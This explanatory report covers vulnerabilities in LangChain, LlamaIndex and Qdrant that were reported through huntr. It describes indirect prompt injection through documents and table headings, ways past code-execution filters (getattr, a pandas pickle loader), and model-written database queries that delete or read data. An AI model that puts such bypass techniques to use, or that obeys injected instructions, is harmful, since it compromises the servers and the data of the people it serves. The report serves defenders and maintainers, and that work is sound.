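# Vulnerabilities reported through huntr in LangChain, LlamaIndex and Qdrant

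## How huntr collected and judged reports on these libraries

Huntr was a bug bounty platform, a website where people could privately report security flaws in open-source software and earn a reward. Adam Nygate founded it in 2020. Protect AI, a security company, bought it in August 2023 and limited it to software for building AI systems. From early 2024 to mid-2026, researchers used it to report flaws in LangChain, LlamaIndex and Qdrant, which are often used in the same application. LangChain and LlamaIndex are orchestration libraries, which pass text between a language model, data sources and tools. Qdrant is a vector database, which finds items by the similarity of their numerical representations.

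### Where outside text enters a chatbot

A company chatbot that answers employees' questions from internal documents might use LlamaIndex and Qdrant. LlamaIndex reads the documents, such as PDFs, web pages and notes, and splits them into chunks. A small model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, which Qdrant stores. When an employee asks a question, the application converts it into numbers too, retrieves the nearest chunks from Qdrant and adds them to the prompt so that the chatbot's language model can use them to answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). LangChain can do the same job as LlamaIndex. Both libraries can also give the language model tools, which are functions that query a database, fetch a web page or run a command. The model calls a tool by writing out a request.

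Whoever wrote a document has therefore written part of the prompt. The employee also supplies text, and the application may copy some of it, such as a file name or a document ID, straight into a database query. The model's reply is outside text too. If a document contains a line telling the model to ignore the question and delete a table, the model may follow that instruction, and its reply then passes what the attacker wanted to whatever code reads it next. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when it arrives in a document or a tool result. Someone with an account on the same server might also be able to swap a file just before the chatbot opens it.

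The text does little damage while the program treats it only as text. If the program runs it as code, an attacker can gain remote code execution, the ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. If the program uses the text as a file name, it may be open to path traversal, where a crafted name reaches files outside the intended folder. Deserialization, which rebuilds program objects from stored text or bytes, is dangerous for a similar reason. Python's pickle format is notorious because loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. A language model may or may not be involved in these attacks.

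### From submission to verdict

A researcher reported a flaw by filling in huntr's form and attaching a proof of concept, a working demonstration on a self-hosted copy of the software. Under huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, only the researcher, the project's maintainers and huntr's administrators could see the report at that stage. Huntr invited the maintainers to accept or reject it. If they did not respond, huntr's team decided within 45 days.

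An accepted report earned a bounty and usually a CVE, a public identifier for one vulnerability with a short record of the affected software. Huntr could issue CVEs itself because it was a CVE numbering authority (CNA), an organization authorized to assign them. MITRE's *Command Injection in run-llama/llama_index* (2024), for example, lists huntr as the assigner. Whoever wrote the accepted patch could earn a separate bounty. Ninety days after submission, the report entered the publication queue, though maintainers could ask for more time.

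Bounties depended on a flaw's severity, which is usually measured by its CVSS score, a rating from 0 to 10 based on how an attacker reaches the flaw and what it lets them do. Researchers sometimes disputed the score. For LlamaIndex, the standard bounties were $1,500 for a critical flaw, $750 for high, $125 for medium and $20 for low.

Many reports ended with the verdict "informative", which meant that huntr acknowledged the report but saw no vulnerability deserving a bounty or a CVE. Huntr asked researchers to consider, before reporting a flaw, whether attackers were likely to exploit it in practice and whether it affected a significant share of the project's users. It also published a list of issues it would probably mark informative unless the maintainers wanted them validated, including local libraries that load pickle files and command injection in a locally installed library that nobody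 can reach remotely.

Those two entries matter a lot for LangChain and LlamaIndex because a library usually has no network port. It becomes reachable when a developer builds a web application on it, so researchers have to imagine such an application to judge whether a flaw is "remotely exploitable". For command injection, huntr made an exception for libraries commonly used in remotely accessible applications. That describes both projects fairly well, but the exception left plenty of room for judgment. Qdrant runs as a server that other programs contact over a network, so the question rarely arises for it.

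Huntr generally respected a maintainer's wish not to issue a CVE, but it kept the right to overrule the maintainer when a flaw put many users at significant risk.

### What the project pages list

A recount of two of huntr's project pages, huntr's *langchain-ai / langchain* as it stood in June 2026 and huntr's *run-llama / llama_index* as it stood in May 2026, gives these outcomes:

| Outcome | LangChain | LlamaIndex |
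|---|---|---|
| CVE listed | 10 | 24 |
| Bounty paid, no CVE listed | 0 | 2 |
| Informative | 15 | 54 |
| Duplicate | 5 | 24 |
| Not applicable | 10 | 22 |
| Pending | 6 | 0 |
| Closed by the reporter | 1 | 3 |
| Spam | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 131 |

LlamaIndex reports earned far more in bounties than LangChain reports. Seven of LangChain's ten CVEs earned $125 each and two earned $20 each, with no bounty shown for the tenth, so the visible total is $915. By June 2026, huntr advertised a bounty of $0 for every grade of LangChain flaw. LlamaIndex's 26 bounties total $23,375. The largest, $3,000, went to a report of SQL injection (slipping database commands into a query) in several of the library's database connectors.

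Informative is the most common outcome on both pages, and some reports with that outcome alleged serious flaws. Seven of LangChain's 15 informative reports are labelled "Critical". On LlamaIndex's page, 29 of the 54 informative reports have the same date, 22 June 2025. It looks like somebody was clearing a backlog, and it seems unlikely that they reviewed each report at length.

Three reports that huntr marked informative in late 2024 nevertheless match CVEs that appeared in January 2026. One CVE, listed in AKAOMA's *langchain CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics*, concerns a LangChain parser for model output that a crafted reply can slow severely. The other two, which CVELogic lists, concern a LlamaIndex query engine that runs model-written database queries without limits and a LlamaIndex function that loads an index from a pickle file.

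The counts are also incomplete. Cyata (2025), a security company, reported a flaw in LangChain's core package through huntr on 4 December 2025. LangChain published an advisory and a CVE on 24 December and awarded $4,000 for the report, but it is missing from the June 2026 page.

Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Poster*, collected 6,427 huntr reports on all kinds of open-source software. Reports on AI projects took 85.7 days on average to review and were more often judged informative or not applicable than reports on other software. huntr's pages give shorter review times for LangChain (18 days) and LlamaIndex (22 days), but they may measure review time differently. Ayala and Garcia also found that 49.5% of the AI flaws with a severity grade remained unfixed after disclosure, compared with 0.3% of graded flaws in other software. Their non-AI reports date from 2021 to 2023 and their AI reports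 from 2023 to 2025, so some of this gap is probably due to the extra time maintainers of non-AI software had to write patches.

The next table sorts the 34 listed CVEs by who supplies the dangerous input, to show how many involve a language model. It relies on the public descriptions in AKAOMA's and CVELogic's lists and the weakness types in *run-llama/llama_index*, another CVE listing.

| Who supplies the dangerous input | LangChain | LlamaIndex | Both |
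|---|---|---|---|
| The model, or the company hosting it | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| A caller or a document | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| A local user | 0 | 3 | 3 |

So about three quarters, including the $3,000 SQL injection, are ordinary software flaws of the kind a web framework or a file converter might have. In most cases in the top row, an attacker gets a model to write something harmful. One unusual case requires a malicious or compromised hosting provider, whose replies the library would run as code on the customer's machine, according to *CVE-2024-4181 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database.

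A few placements are debatable. LangChain's web-request toolkit falls under the model because, in an agent, the model picks the address to fetch. Two flaws involving links planted in a folder of notes fall under documents, though planting such a link may require an account on the machine. One command-line flaw falls under local users, though a carelessly written web application could expose it to everyone. Moving any of these would change a cell by one or two, and the middle row would still be by far the largest.

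The bigger problem with the table is selection, because it covers only reports that huntr and the maintainers accepted. The rules excluded a good deal of code designed to act on a model's output, particularly in LangChain.

### What LangChain agreed to count as a flaw

In 2024 LangChain adopted huntr as its official reporting channel and set out the terms in its *Updated security policy*. The main packages were eligible for bounties, but langchain-experimental was not, and LangChain warned that it would mark reports on that package as "interesting or waste of time". (LlamaIndex also has an exemption for experimental code.) LangChain excluded tools as well, reasoning that they interact with the real world and that developers are responsible for the security of the ones they use. If the documentation for a piece of code already carried a security notice, LangChain would decide case by case,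 probably without awarding a bounty.

What counted as a valid vulnerability varied somewhat. A February 2024 report on huntr described how LangChain's request tools fetch any address they are given, which could include addresses inside a company's own network. The verdict was "not applicable". In June 2025, a report of much the same weakness in the request toolkit received a CVE, with no bounty shown.

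LangChain has rewritten its rules twice since. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2026, listed prompt injection "without demonstrated exploitability" among the reports that usually earn no reward. The current rules are on Intigriti, another bug bounty platform. LangChain now accepts prompt injection only as a way to exploit a vulnerability in a framework's code. Flaws that appear only after a developer relaxes a secure default are also out of scope.

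The maintainers have a decent case for drawing the line there. A shell tool is meant to run shell commands, and the maintainers can't know which ones a particular company wants. Kennedy (2026) drafted a threat model along these lines, with the help of AI agents, in *docs*, a proposed addition to LangChain's repository that was still open in April 2026. In the draft, LangChain's shell tool passes model-written commands to the command line with no validation, "by design", and separate execution policies provide the isolation. Developers are the ones who can limit the damage, so LangChain advises them to assume that a model will use any permission it has and may, for example, delete data if the database password allows it. It recommends read-only credentials, access to a single directory, and running the agent in a container, preferably in combination, since any one layer can fail. The maintainers'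 position is also practical, because nobody knows how to make a model immune to manipulation. If manipulation alone counted as a vulnerability in the library, every release would have one that no patch could fix.

Researchers reply that developers can't guard a boundary they don't know about. The flaw Cyata reported is their best example. LangChain's core package marked its own stored objects with a special key but failed to neutralize that key when it appeared in other data, including fields that a model's reply can influence. The harmful data could then travel through 12 distinct flows in event streaming, logging or message history. Developers hadn't asked for model output to be turned into program objects, and by default, the step that rebuilt the objects could read secrets from the server's environment. Cyata wrote that "LLM output is an untrusted input", and the library itself should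 treat it that way. One LangChain reviewer partly concedes the point about awareness in the comments on Kennedy's draft, objecting that the sandbox for one template format "isn't that sandboxed" and that most users don't realize it.

These positions are closer than they sound. Cyata's flaw would qualify under the Intigriti rule, because the missing check was in LangChain's own code and prompt injection was only one way to reach it. The remaining dispute is over code that is meant to act on model output but has a weak check or a permissive default. Since the current rule covers "default behavior" and excludes unusual configurations, whether a report qualifies depends heavily on which defaults the maintainers choose. LangChain tightened its defaults after Cyata's report.

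### The end of the programme

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, acquired huntr in July 2025. By then, reports on LlamaIndex were already producing fewer new findings. The 42 newest reports on its huntr page date from July 2025 to January 2026, and none has a CVE. Ten of the newest 13 are duplicates.

The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many widely used open-source projects, also noticed the decline. In *huntr.com discontinued*, it announced that it would take no more reports from the platform because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Most reports reaching Apache by any route now involved a language model, and Apache found the ones from huntr especially sloppy. It told huntr of its decision and got no response.

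Huntr was not alone in this. Google paused vulnerability submissions for its open-source products on 1 October 2026, according to *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects. The study also cites a March 2026 interview in which Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, said AI bug reports had gone from junk to legitimate almost overnight. The sloppiness may therefore reflect the kind of reports bounties attract more than AI-written reports in general.

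In *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, huntr blamed the bounty model, with its triage delays, duplicates and arguments over severity. It replaced the programme with timed competitions in which people attack AI agents that huntr sets up. According to its closing notice, huntr stopped taking new reports on open-source software on 30 June 2026 and locked existing ones on 31 July. Reports not processed by then stay private and earn no bounty, which would include the six pending LangChain reports if nobody got to them in time. Researchers and maintainers kept access to their old reports until 30 August, and huntr did not guarantee any access after the end of October. The CVE records survive elsewhere, but each is only about a paragraph long and lacks the step-by-step demonstrations that were in the reports.

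LangChain now takes reports through Intigriti. By 5 December 2026 it had received 190 submissions there and accepted 25, about 13%. The programme is described on its page as having no bounties, but the same page shows $13,250 in payouts, with an average of $631. In February LangChain refused all AI-generated reports; it now rejects them unless someone has checked them by hand and backed them with a working demonstration.

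Qdrant runs its own bug bounty programme, with a web portal and a security email address. The programme's scope, set out in Qdrant's *Bug Bounty Program Overview*, lists the cloud application and the website but not the open-source server, which is the part researchers examined through huntr.

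## Model output run as Python code

Both LangChain and LlamaIndex have features that prompt a model to write a short Python program and then run it. This is useful for sums and large tables, which a program handles more reliably than a model does. It also makes remote code execution easy for an attacker, because the features are designed to run code.

### From a question to a running program

LlamaIndex's PandasQueryEngine answers questions about a table in pandas, a popular Python library for data analysis. Suppose someone loads a table of sales and asks which region sold the most in March. LlamaIndex sends the model the question along with a preview of the table, which contains the column headings and the first few rows. The model replies with a line or two of Python that selects the March rows, adds up the sales for each region and picks the largest. LlamaIndex extracts the code from the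 reply, runs it on the full table and returns the result as text. In pseudocode:

```
preview = column headings and first rows of the table
code    = ask_model(instructions + preview + question)
check(code)
answer  = run(code, table)
return answer
```

The earliest versions had no `check` step.

An attacker can influence the code through the question or the preview. On a public website, a visitor can ask for a command to be run instead of asking about sales. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) found in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* that a plain request was enough for LangChain's table tools, while with LlamaIndex they first had to use prompts to override the model's instructions.

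The preview is the more worrying route because the person asking the question may be innocent. HiddenLayer's *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024) describes a table with a column heading containing an instruction for the model to ignore the question and return a particular line of code. This is an indirect prompt injection because an attacker could publish such a table on a website and wait for somebody to load it.

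### LangChain's calculators

LangChain had this problem before huntr covered it. LLMMathChain answered mathematical questions by passing model-written code to exec, Python's built-in function for running text as a program. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) lists versions up to 0.0.131 as vulnerable to prompt injection, and Safety, a vulnerability database, gives 0.0.142 as the fixed version. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Later that year, INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) recorded another LangChain flaw with the same score, in its use of numexpr, a library for evaluating mathematical expressions that could also run other code if given malicious input.

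PALChain, which turned word problems into Python, was repaired several times. Palo Alto Networks, which later bought huntr, examined one of the repairs in September 2023. By then PALChain had a check that parsed the model's code into a syntax tree, a structured map of the program. The check could refuse import statements, which load Python modules, and calls to any of four dangerous functions. The researchers got past it with a built-in function that imports a module when given its name as text. Calling that function doesn't require an import statement, so that ban didn't apply, and the function wasn't one of the four the check could block.

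GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) describes the flaw as a bypass of the fix for an earlier one, CVE-2023-36258. LangChain extended the blocklist in version 0.0.306, but this fix was also bypassed. According to Averlon's *CVE-2024-27444*, the longer list still allowed eight of Python's internal attributes, any of which could lead to arbitrary code execution. Fluid Attacks' *Insecure service configuration In langchain-experimental* gives 0.0.52 of the experimental package as the fixed version.

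Researchers found all of these outside huntr. Later huntr reports on PALChain were closed as informative or duplicate. PALChain was in langchain-experimental, which LangChain had excluded from bounties, and the package's download page had carried a warning since September 2023.

### LlamaIndex's safe_eval and safe_exec

LlamaIndex's history was similar, except that huntr accepted some of the reports. Liu and colleagues discovered the original flaw in PandasQueryEngine, which affected version 0.7.13 and earlier and scored 9.8. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39662* (2023) gives 0.9.14 as the fixed version.

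LlamaIndex responded by wrapping two of Python's built-in functions, eval and exec. Eval computes a single expression and returns its value, while exec runs whole statements. The query engine passes everything before the last line of the model's code to safe_exec and the last line to safe_eval, which returns the answer. Both wrappers inspect the code before running it. They accept only packages on an allowlist and a limited set of built-in functions, and they look for underscores in the names the code uses. Python marks its internal attributes with underscores, and a program can follow those attributes from a harmless object, such as a number, through other objects to functions that run commands.

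In April 2024 huntr accepted two reports of ways to bypass the wrappers. OSV's *CVE-2024-3098* (2024) describes a bypass of the 2023 fix in safe_eval, which the reporter demonstrated by creating a file on the machine. Averlon's *CVE-2024-3271* describes the other, which used code with no underscores. According to Miggo's *CVE-2024-3271*, this worked because the wrappers allowed getattr, a built-in function that fetches part of an object by a name given as text, and the check didn't account for what an attacker could reach that way. Both flaws scored 9.8, and LlamaIndex fixed them in 0.10.24. The patch for CVE-2024-3271 removed getattr and the related hasattr from the permitted functions.

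Huntr's verdicts on two similar reports that spring are hard to reconcile. It lists "safe_exec bypass lead to RCE", dated 25 April, as not applicable. A report on remote code execution "by using safe_exec", dated three days later, earned the full bounty for a critical flaw but has no CVE. The demonstrations may have differed in ways that aren't clear from the titles.

The attack HiddenLayer reported in June 2024 used no forbidden names or functions. The allowlist had three small modules that come with Python, for mathematics, times and dates, and six large outside libraries, including pandas. Pandas has a function that loads a pickle file from a web address, which runs any code hidden in the file. If the model writes one line that calls this function, the line passes the check and the hidden code runs. Other pandas functions could read or overwrite files on the machine.

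Liu and colleagues also list a way to bypass LlamaIndex's fix using an outside library. The newer of the two LlamaIndex versions they tested was 0.10.25, so the April patch apparently did not block it.

### Why the filters fail, and what a container changes

A filter has to predict what a program will do from its text, which is especially hard in Python because code can build a function's name at runtime and then look up the function by that name. A blocklist fails if its author overlooks one way around it. An allowlist is better, but it fails if a permitted function does more than the list's author realized, and LlamaIndex's developers probably haven't audited every function in six large libraries. If LlamaIndex banned the pickle loader, the next researcher would look for a similar function.

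A miss can also have severe consequences, because the model's code runs inside the application's own process and can read whatever the application can, including passwords and the keys for paid AI services.

Python's developers once offered their own restricted mode, but they disabled it in version 2.3 and removed it in Python 3, according to the *rexec* documentation. Vizro is a charting library with an allowlist much like LlamaIndex's. Vizro's developers warn that such safeguards "can never be 100% effective" and tell users to run the system in an isolated environment.

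A container provides that isolation. The application sends the code and a copy of the table to a separate environment with its own files, and gets back only the answer. HiddenLayer's pickle file would still run there, but it could access little besides the sales table. The container must also have no passwords and no network access, or the attacker could send the table elsewhere. Even then, the attacker could return a false answer.

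Liu and colleagues found two routes to code execution in Auto-GPT, an early AI agent, but counted neither as a vulnerability because the code ran in a container. They note that starting a container for each piece of code slows the application down, and that other researchers had already escaped from Auto-GPT's container by overwriting its configuration file. Two of the applications they tested ran the code in the user's browser instead, which protects the server but makes the first visit slow and limits which libraries the code can use.

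Containers can fail, but their record here is much better than the filters'. A filter is still useful as an extra layer, but it shouldn't be the only protection for a public website's server.

### When the model's host is the attacker

CVE-2024-4181 also involves eval and a model's reply, but the attacker is the model's hosting provider. LlamaIndex's RunGptLLM class connects an application to models served through RunGpt, a framework from the company Jina AI. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-324* (2024) traces the flaw to improper use of eval in this class. Because the provider controls the reply, it can write whatever it likes without using prompt injection or even running a model.

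LlamaIndex fixed the flaw in 0.10.13. This kind of flaw is much easier to fix than the one in PandasQueryEngine. A client that only fetches a reply has no reason to run it as code, so the developers can switch to a parser that treats the reply as data. The same change would stop PandasQueryEngine from working.

### The exemption for experimental code

LlamaIndex answered HiddenLayer on the day it received the report. Its security policy exempted the experimental package from CVEs because the danger was "already known", and both the documentation and the code included instructions for developers to take precautions. The policy also exempted Evaporate, a LlamaIndex feature that extracts facts from documents. Evaporate prompts the model to write an extraction function and runs the result without checking it, as HiddenLayer's *Exec on untrusted LLM output leading to arbitrary code execution*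 explains. According to a comment in Evaporate's code, there are "definitely security holes with this approach".

When huntr accepted CVE-2024-3271, safe_eval was in LlamaIndex's core package. By version 0.10.29 it was in the experimental package, where a flaw with the same consequences no longer qualified for a CVE. This exemption was convenient for the maintainers, but they weren't hiding anything. Developers now had to choose a package with "experimental" in its name, which is a clearer warning than a paragraph in the documentation.

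In June 2025, huntr marked a report on code injection in safe_exec as informative. On 31 December, it closed two more reports on the wrappers as duplicates. One of these combined safe_exec with a malicious pickle file, which appears to match what HiddenLayer had reported a year and a half earlier. A report on prompt injection in Evaporate, dated 4 January 2026, was also marked as a duplicate. These verdicts support the maintainers' claim that the problems were known, and suggest that they were still present. They don't show whether ordinary developers had noticed the warnings, since a bounty hunter has reason to submit a report even after seeing them.

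Liu and colleagues provide better evidence about developers. They built a tool that traces backwards from functions that run code to the functions that developers call. They used it to find 20 vulnerabilities across 11 frameworks, including five in LangChain and two in LlamaIndex. They then collected 51 web applications that seemed likely to use such functions, 24 with public source code and 27 without.

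The researchers checked whether each application was really running code by asking it for things a model was unlikely to guess, such as the hash of a random string (a kind of numerical fingerprint). Twenty applications passed, and 16 of those ran the researchers' commands. Fourteen gave the researchers full remote control of the server, and four of these also gave them administrator rights. Another application was open to SQL injection. Most of the others were broken or couldn't run code.

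The researchers looked for applications that were likely to be vulnerable, so the overall rate of one in three is weak evidence about AI applications in general. The 16 out of 20 is more informative because it shows that developers were putting these functions on public websites with hardly any protection. LangChain and LlamaIndex strengthened their warnings after the researchers contacted them, so the study can't show whether the stronger warnings work.

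A CVE reaches developers who would miss a warning, because many companies use scanners that automatically flag packages with known vulnerabilities. The maintainers could reply that a CVE for a feature designed to run code would never list a fixed version, so scanners would flag the package permanently, though that might be desirable for a package like this one.

### A disputed fix in 2026

In *Infrastructure Compromise*, Ponte (2026) accuses LlamaIndex of rejecting his report of a flaw and then quietly fixing it. He sent the report through huntr on 27 March 2026. In version 0.14.19, a function for downloading datasets accepted any destination folder. Ponte argued that an attacker who manipulated an AI agent into supplying the path could overwrite LlamaIndex's own Python files, and the new code would run the next time the application loaded the library. He gave the flaw the maximum score of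 10.

According to Ponte, the maintainers marked the report not applicable because a registry of permitted file names prevented the attack and because securing the environment was the user's job. He objected that the registry checked the file's name but not its folder. A week after his report, version 0.14.20 deleted the code he had reported, in a change labelled as cleanup. Ponte says that 0.14.21 refined the fix. LlamaIndex issued no CVE for scanners to flag in older versions.

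His objection about the folder seems sound, but the rest is less convincing. The demonstration he printed calls the function directly, with a simulated file write and no model, so it shows which path the function would have opened. He refers to separate recordings of the complete attack. The deletion is consistent with a quiet fix, but also with the maintainers simply removing old code. His dates are also odd, because he dates the last part of the repair to 3 May, in a version of a companion package that he says LlamaIndex already required on 20 April.

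### How well models repair these flaws

AI models may do some of the repair work. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they do it. The study gathered 2,888 vulnerability records from three public databases, covering the 230 open-source projects on huntr's list of targets. Five researchers reviewed the records and kept 116 for a benchmark called LiLCVE. An attacker can exploit 41 of these only through a language model. The other 75 are in the same kind of software but can be exploited without one. Running model-written code or expressions accounts for 20 of the 41, more than any other category, and about half of the 41 are critical.

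Ma and colleagues then paired five repair programs with four models. They counted a patch as a success only if the software still built, its normal features still worked and the patch blocked every attack in the tests. On average, the 20 pairings repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws that involve a model, 10.8 percentage points below their rate on the other 75. The most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but left an attack open.

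Results varied widely around the averages. The repair program OpenHands fixed 3 of the 41 flaws with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 22 with the newer GPT-5.2-Codex, including 15 of the 20 that involve running code. With GPT-5.2-Codex, its success rate was only about two percentage points lower on the 41 than on the 75. All four models are less capable than the best available in December 2026, so current models would probably do better.

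Passing this benchmark may not mean that the software is safe. The researchers wrote several variants of each attack but kept only those that the project's official fix blocks. If the official fix is a filter that misses some attacks, a model can pass by writing one that misses the same attacks. LlamaIndex's 0.10.24 patch stopped the attacks reported by then, but HiddenLayer got around the filter two months later.

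## Model output turned into database queries and program objects

Developers have a reliable defence against hostile text in database queries, but it doesn't help when a model writes the query. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by customer name. If the program pastes the name into the query, a visitor can type a name that contains extra database commands, and the database will run them. This is called SQL injection, after SQL, the most common query language. A parameterised query, or prepared statement, prevents it by leaving a placeholder where the name belongs and sending the name separately, so the name can't change what the query does.

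```
pasted value:     run("find orders for " + name)
parameterised:    run("find orders for ?", name)
model-written:    query = ask_model(question)
                  run(query)
```

In the last case there is no separate value to protect. An attacker who persuades the model to delete all the orders gets a valid deletion query. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) therefore recommends limits on the query itself, such as a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, a check on the query's structure and a ban on destructive commands. The read-only account is the most reliable of these because the database enforces it however the query is worded. A check that inspects the query can miss attacks, as the failed Python filters did.

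### LangChain's graph database chain

LangChain's GraphCypherQAChain answers questions using data from Neo4j, a database that stores items (nodes) and the links between them (relationships). LangChain's code gives a model the user's question and the schema, which describes the kinds of nodes and relationships in the database. The code extracts a query written in Cypher, Neo4j's query language, from the model's reply, sends it to Neo4j, and asks a model to turn the results into an answer.

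Several of the chain's options offer very little protection, although they look like safeguards. By default the chain keeps only the first ten results, but it applies this limit after the query has run. A developer can leave some types of data out of the schema, which removes them from the model's prompt, but a query can still reach them. An optional corrector compares the query's relationships with the schema, so a query that deletes every node should pass because it needn't mention any relationships.

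Liad Levy reported the resulting flaw, CVE-2024-8309, through huntr. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Leading to SQL Injection in GraphCypherQAChain* describes an attack in which a user tells the chain to run a query that deletes all the nodes. Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting langchain-community package, versions [0.2.5,0.2.19)* (2024) gives a milder example, in which an agent uses the chain as a tool and adds a node of the attacker's choosing. An attacker could also read private data, including other customers' data if a company stores it in the same database.

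According to OSV's *GHSA-45pg-36p6-83v9* (2024), the fixed versions are 0.2.19 of langchain-community and 0.2.0 of the main langchain package. The first remedy Protect AI lists is an opt-in flag that is off by default, and LangChain's code now has one. The chain won't start until the developer sets `allow_dangerous_requests` to true, and the error message includes an instruction to narrow the database account's permissions. The flag makes the risk harder to take by accident, but once it is set, the chain sends the model's query to the database just as before. LangChain's *GraphCypherQAChain* documentation still describes limited permissions as the best protection.

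Neo4j would refuse the deletion if the account were read-only. The attacker could still read anything the account can read, so a company that keeps several customers' data in one database also needs to restrict each customer's questions to that customer's data. A read-only account also doesn't prevent false answers, because the chatbot only has to read a record containing malicious instructions. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an earlier attack by Pedro and colleagues on a chatbot that answers questions about job postings. The attacker added a record instructing the model to reply that there were no postings, and the next person who asked got that answer.

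The severity of this flaw depends on what one assumes about the developer. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* rates it 4.9 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rates it 9.8. Red Hat considers the impact low because the documentation told developers to control access and because an attacker needs an application that accepts users' input. The second condition offers little reassurance, since nearly every chatbot accepts users' input. It matters more how many developers had restricted the database account, which neither score measures.

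Huntr paid $125 for the report. Two reports concerned create_sql_agent, a LangChain feature that lets a model query SQL databases. One alleged SQL injection and the other alleged that an attacker could read and write files, but huntr marked both as informative. LangChain judges features with a security notice case by case, which may explain those verdicts. But GraphCypherQAChain's documentation also had a warning, so it isn't clear why the two features were treated differently.

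### From a query to a file or a command

Three LlamaIndex flaws show that a query can do more than damage data, because many databases can also read and write files, load add-ons or start other programs.

LlamaIndex's DuckDB retriever searches documents held in DuckDB, a database that runs inside the application's process. GitLab's *CVE-2024-11958* (2025) traces the flaw to queries built without prepared statements. The title of the huntr report places the injection in the prompt, so the dangerous text was probably the user's search, pasted into the query. If so, the attacker doesn't need to fool a model. DuckDB lets a query install extensions, including shellfs, which lets queries run shell commands, so an attacker who can add SQL to the search can take over the application. LlamaIndex fixed this in version 0.4.0 of the retriever's package. A prepared statement is a complete remedy because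 the search text is a value.

The JSON analysis engine, JSONalyzeQueryEngine, loads records into a temporary database and has a model write SQL to answer questions about them. OSV's *CVE-2024-12911* (2025) describes SQL injection through prompt injection that lets an attacker create files and make the application unavailable. The attacker most likely creates files by opening a second database file, because the engine uses SQLite, which creates that file if it doesn't exist. A query can also keep a database busy more or less indefinitely.

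OSV gives 0.5.1 as the fixed version, while Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-12911 llama-index* (2025) gives 0.12.3. LlamaIndex had already reached 0.7.13 in 2023, so 0.5.1 probably refers to a companion package and 0.12.3 to the main one. Neither record explains what the patch changed. It must have done more than switch to prepared statements, because the model still has to write the query.

The third flaw, CVE-2024-12909, is in FinanceChatLlamaPack, a template for a finance chatbot. Huntr graded it critical and paid $1,500 for a report titled "SQL Injection to RCE" (remote code execution). Few details are public, but that outcome is plausible for a database running as a separate server. PostgreSQL, for example, lets an administrator's account run programs on the server, so SQL injection in an application that connects with such an account would let an attacker do the same. Developers also copy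 and edit templates, and a new release doesn't fix the copies.

### When the caller's input is enough

CVE-2025-1793, which earned the $3,000 bounty, is an SQL injection in several of the LlamaIndex connectors that add, search for and delete documents in vector stores. It doesn't involve a model. Judging by the titles of related reports, the flaw appears to be in the delete function, which takes a document's ID. If an application lets users choose the ID and the connector pastes it into the delete command, a user can add their own commands. A similar flaw in the DuckDB connector, CVE-2025-1750, could lead to remote code execution and earned $1,500.

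Prepared statements prevent SQL injection when the input is a value, such as an ID. They generally can't take table or column names as parameters, so a connector that accepts those names from a user needs an allowlist. A December 2025 report, which huntr marked informative, alleged this sort of weakness in LlamaIndex's PostgreSQL connector, where the name of a metadata field reached the query.

Huntr's verdicts on injection reports are also uneven. On 22 June 2025, less than three weeks after the date on the $3,000 report, it marked ten LlamaIndex reports of database injection as informative. Two, on the OceanBase and Relyt connectors, have titles that look much like those of accepted reports. Another described a claimed bypass of the latest patch for Oracle's database. Some of the ten may have been wrong or may have repeated earlier reports, but the verdicts are not evidence that those connectors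 were safe.

### How ordinary data became a LangChain object

The flaw Cyata found in LangChain's core package, CVE-2025-68664, comes from a similar confusion between data and commands. Microsoft therefore describes it as a classic injection flaw.

LangChain often saves objects, such as chat messages, as dictionaries (sets of named fields) so that it can rebuild them later. It adds a field called "lc" to mark each dictionary as a LangChain object, and when it reloads the data, it rebuilds objects only from dictionaries with that mark. The functions that saved data, dumps() and dumpd(), didn't check whether ordinary data already contained an "lc" field. If an attacker got such a dictionary into a message's metadata, LangChain saved it unchanged and later rebuilt whatever object it described. The fix wraps these dictionaries when saving them, so that the loader unwraps them as plain data.

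Along with the text a user sees, LangChain keeps extra details about a model's reply in fields called `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) says the most common attack uses prompt injection to control those fields, which a streaming feature then saves and reloads.

The public evidence doesn't show how reliably an attacker can make a real model fill those fields. The advisory's demonstration starts with the attacker's dictionary already inside the program, so it proves only that the program can confuse data with objects. Cyata withheld its full exploit to give security teams time to update.

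The advisory lists 12 affected flows, which fall into these groups:

| What LangChain reloads | Affected features | Flows |
|---|---|---|
| Streamed events and logs | `astream_events` version 1, `astream_log` | 2 |
| Message history | `RunnableWithMessageHistory` | 1 |
| Data the developer saves or loads directly | `dumps` or `dumpd` followed by a load, direct use of `load` or `loads` | 2 |
| Stored documents | `InMemoryVectorStore.load`, `create_lc_store` or `create_kv_docstore`, `MultiVectorRetriever` | 3 |
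| Cached replies | Caches in langchain-community | 1 |
| Records of earlier runs | `StringRunEvaluatorChain`, `LangSmithRunChatLoader` | 2 |
| Shared components | `hub.pull`, which downloads from LangChain Hub | 1 |

Version 2 of `astream_events` was not vulnerable.

### Secret theft and code execution

Cyata confirmed that an attacker could steal secrets. Applications commonly keep passwords and keys for paid services in environment variables, which are settings supplied to a program from outside its code. LangChain's format has an object that represents a secret by naming an environment variable, and the loader replaced this object with the variable's value. The attacker could read the secret if the application then showed them the rebuilt data, perhaps in the message history.

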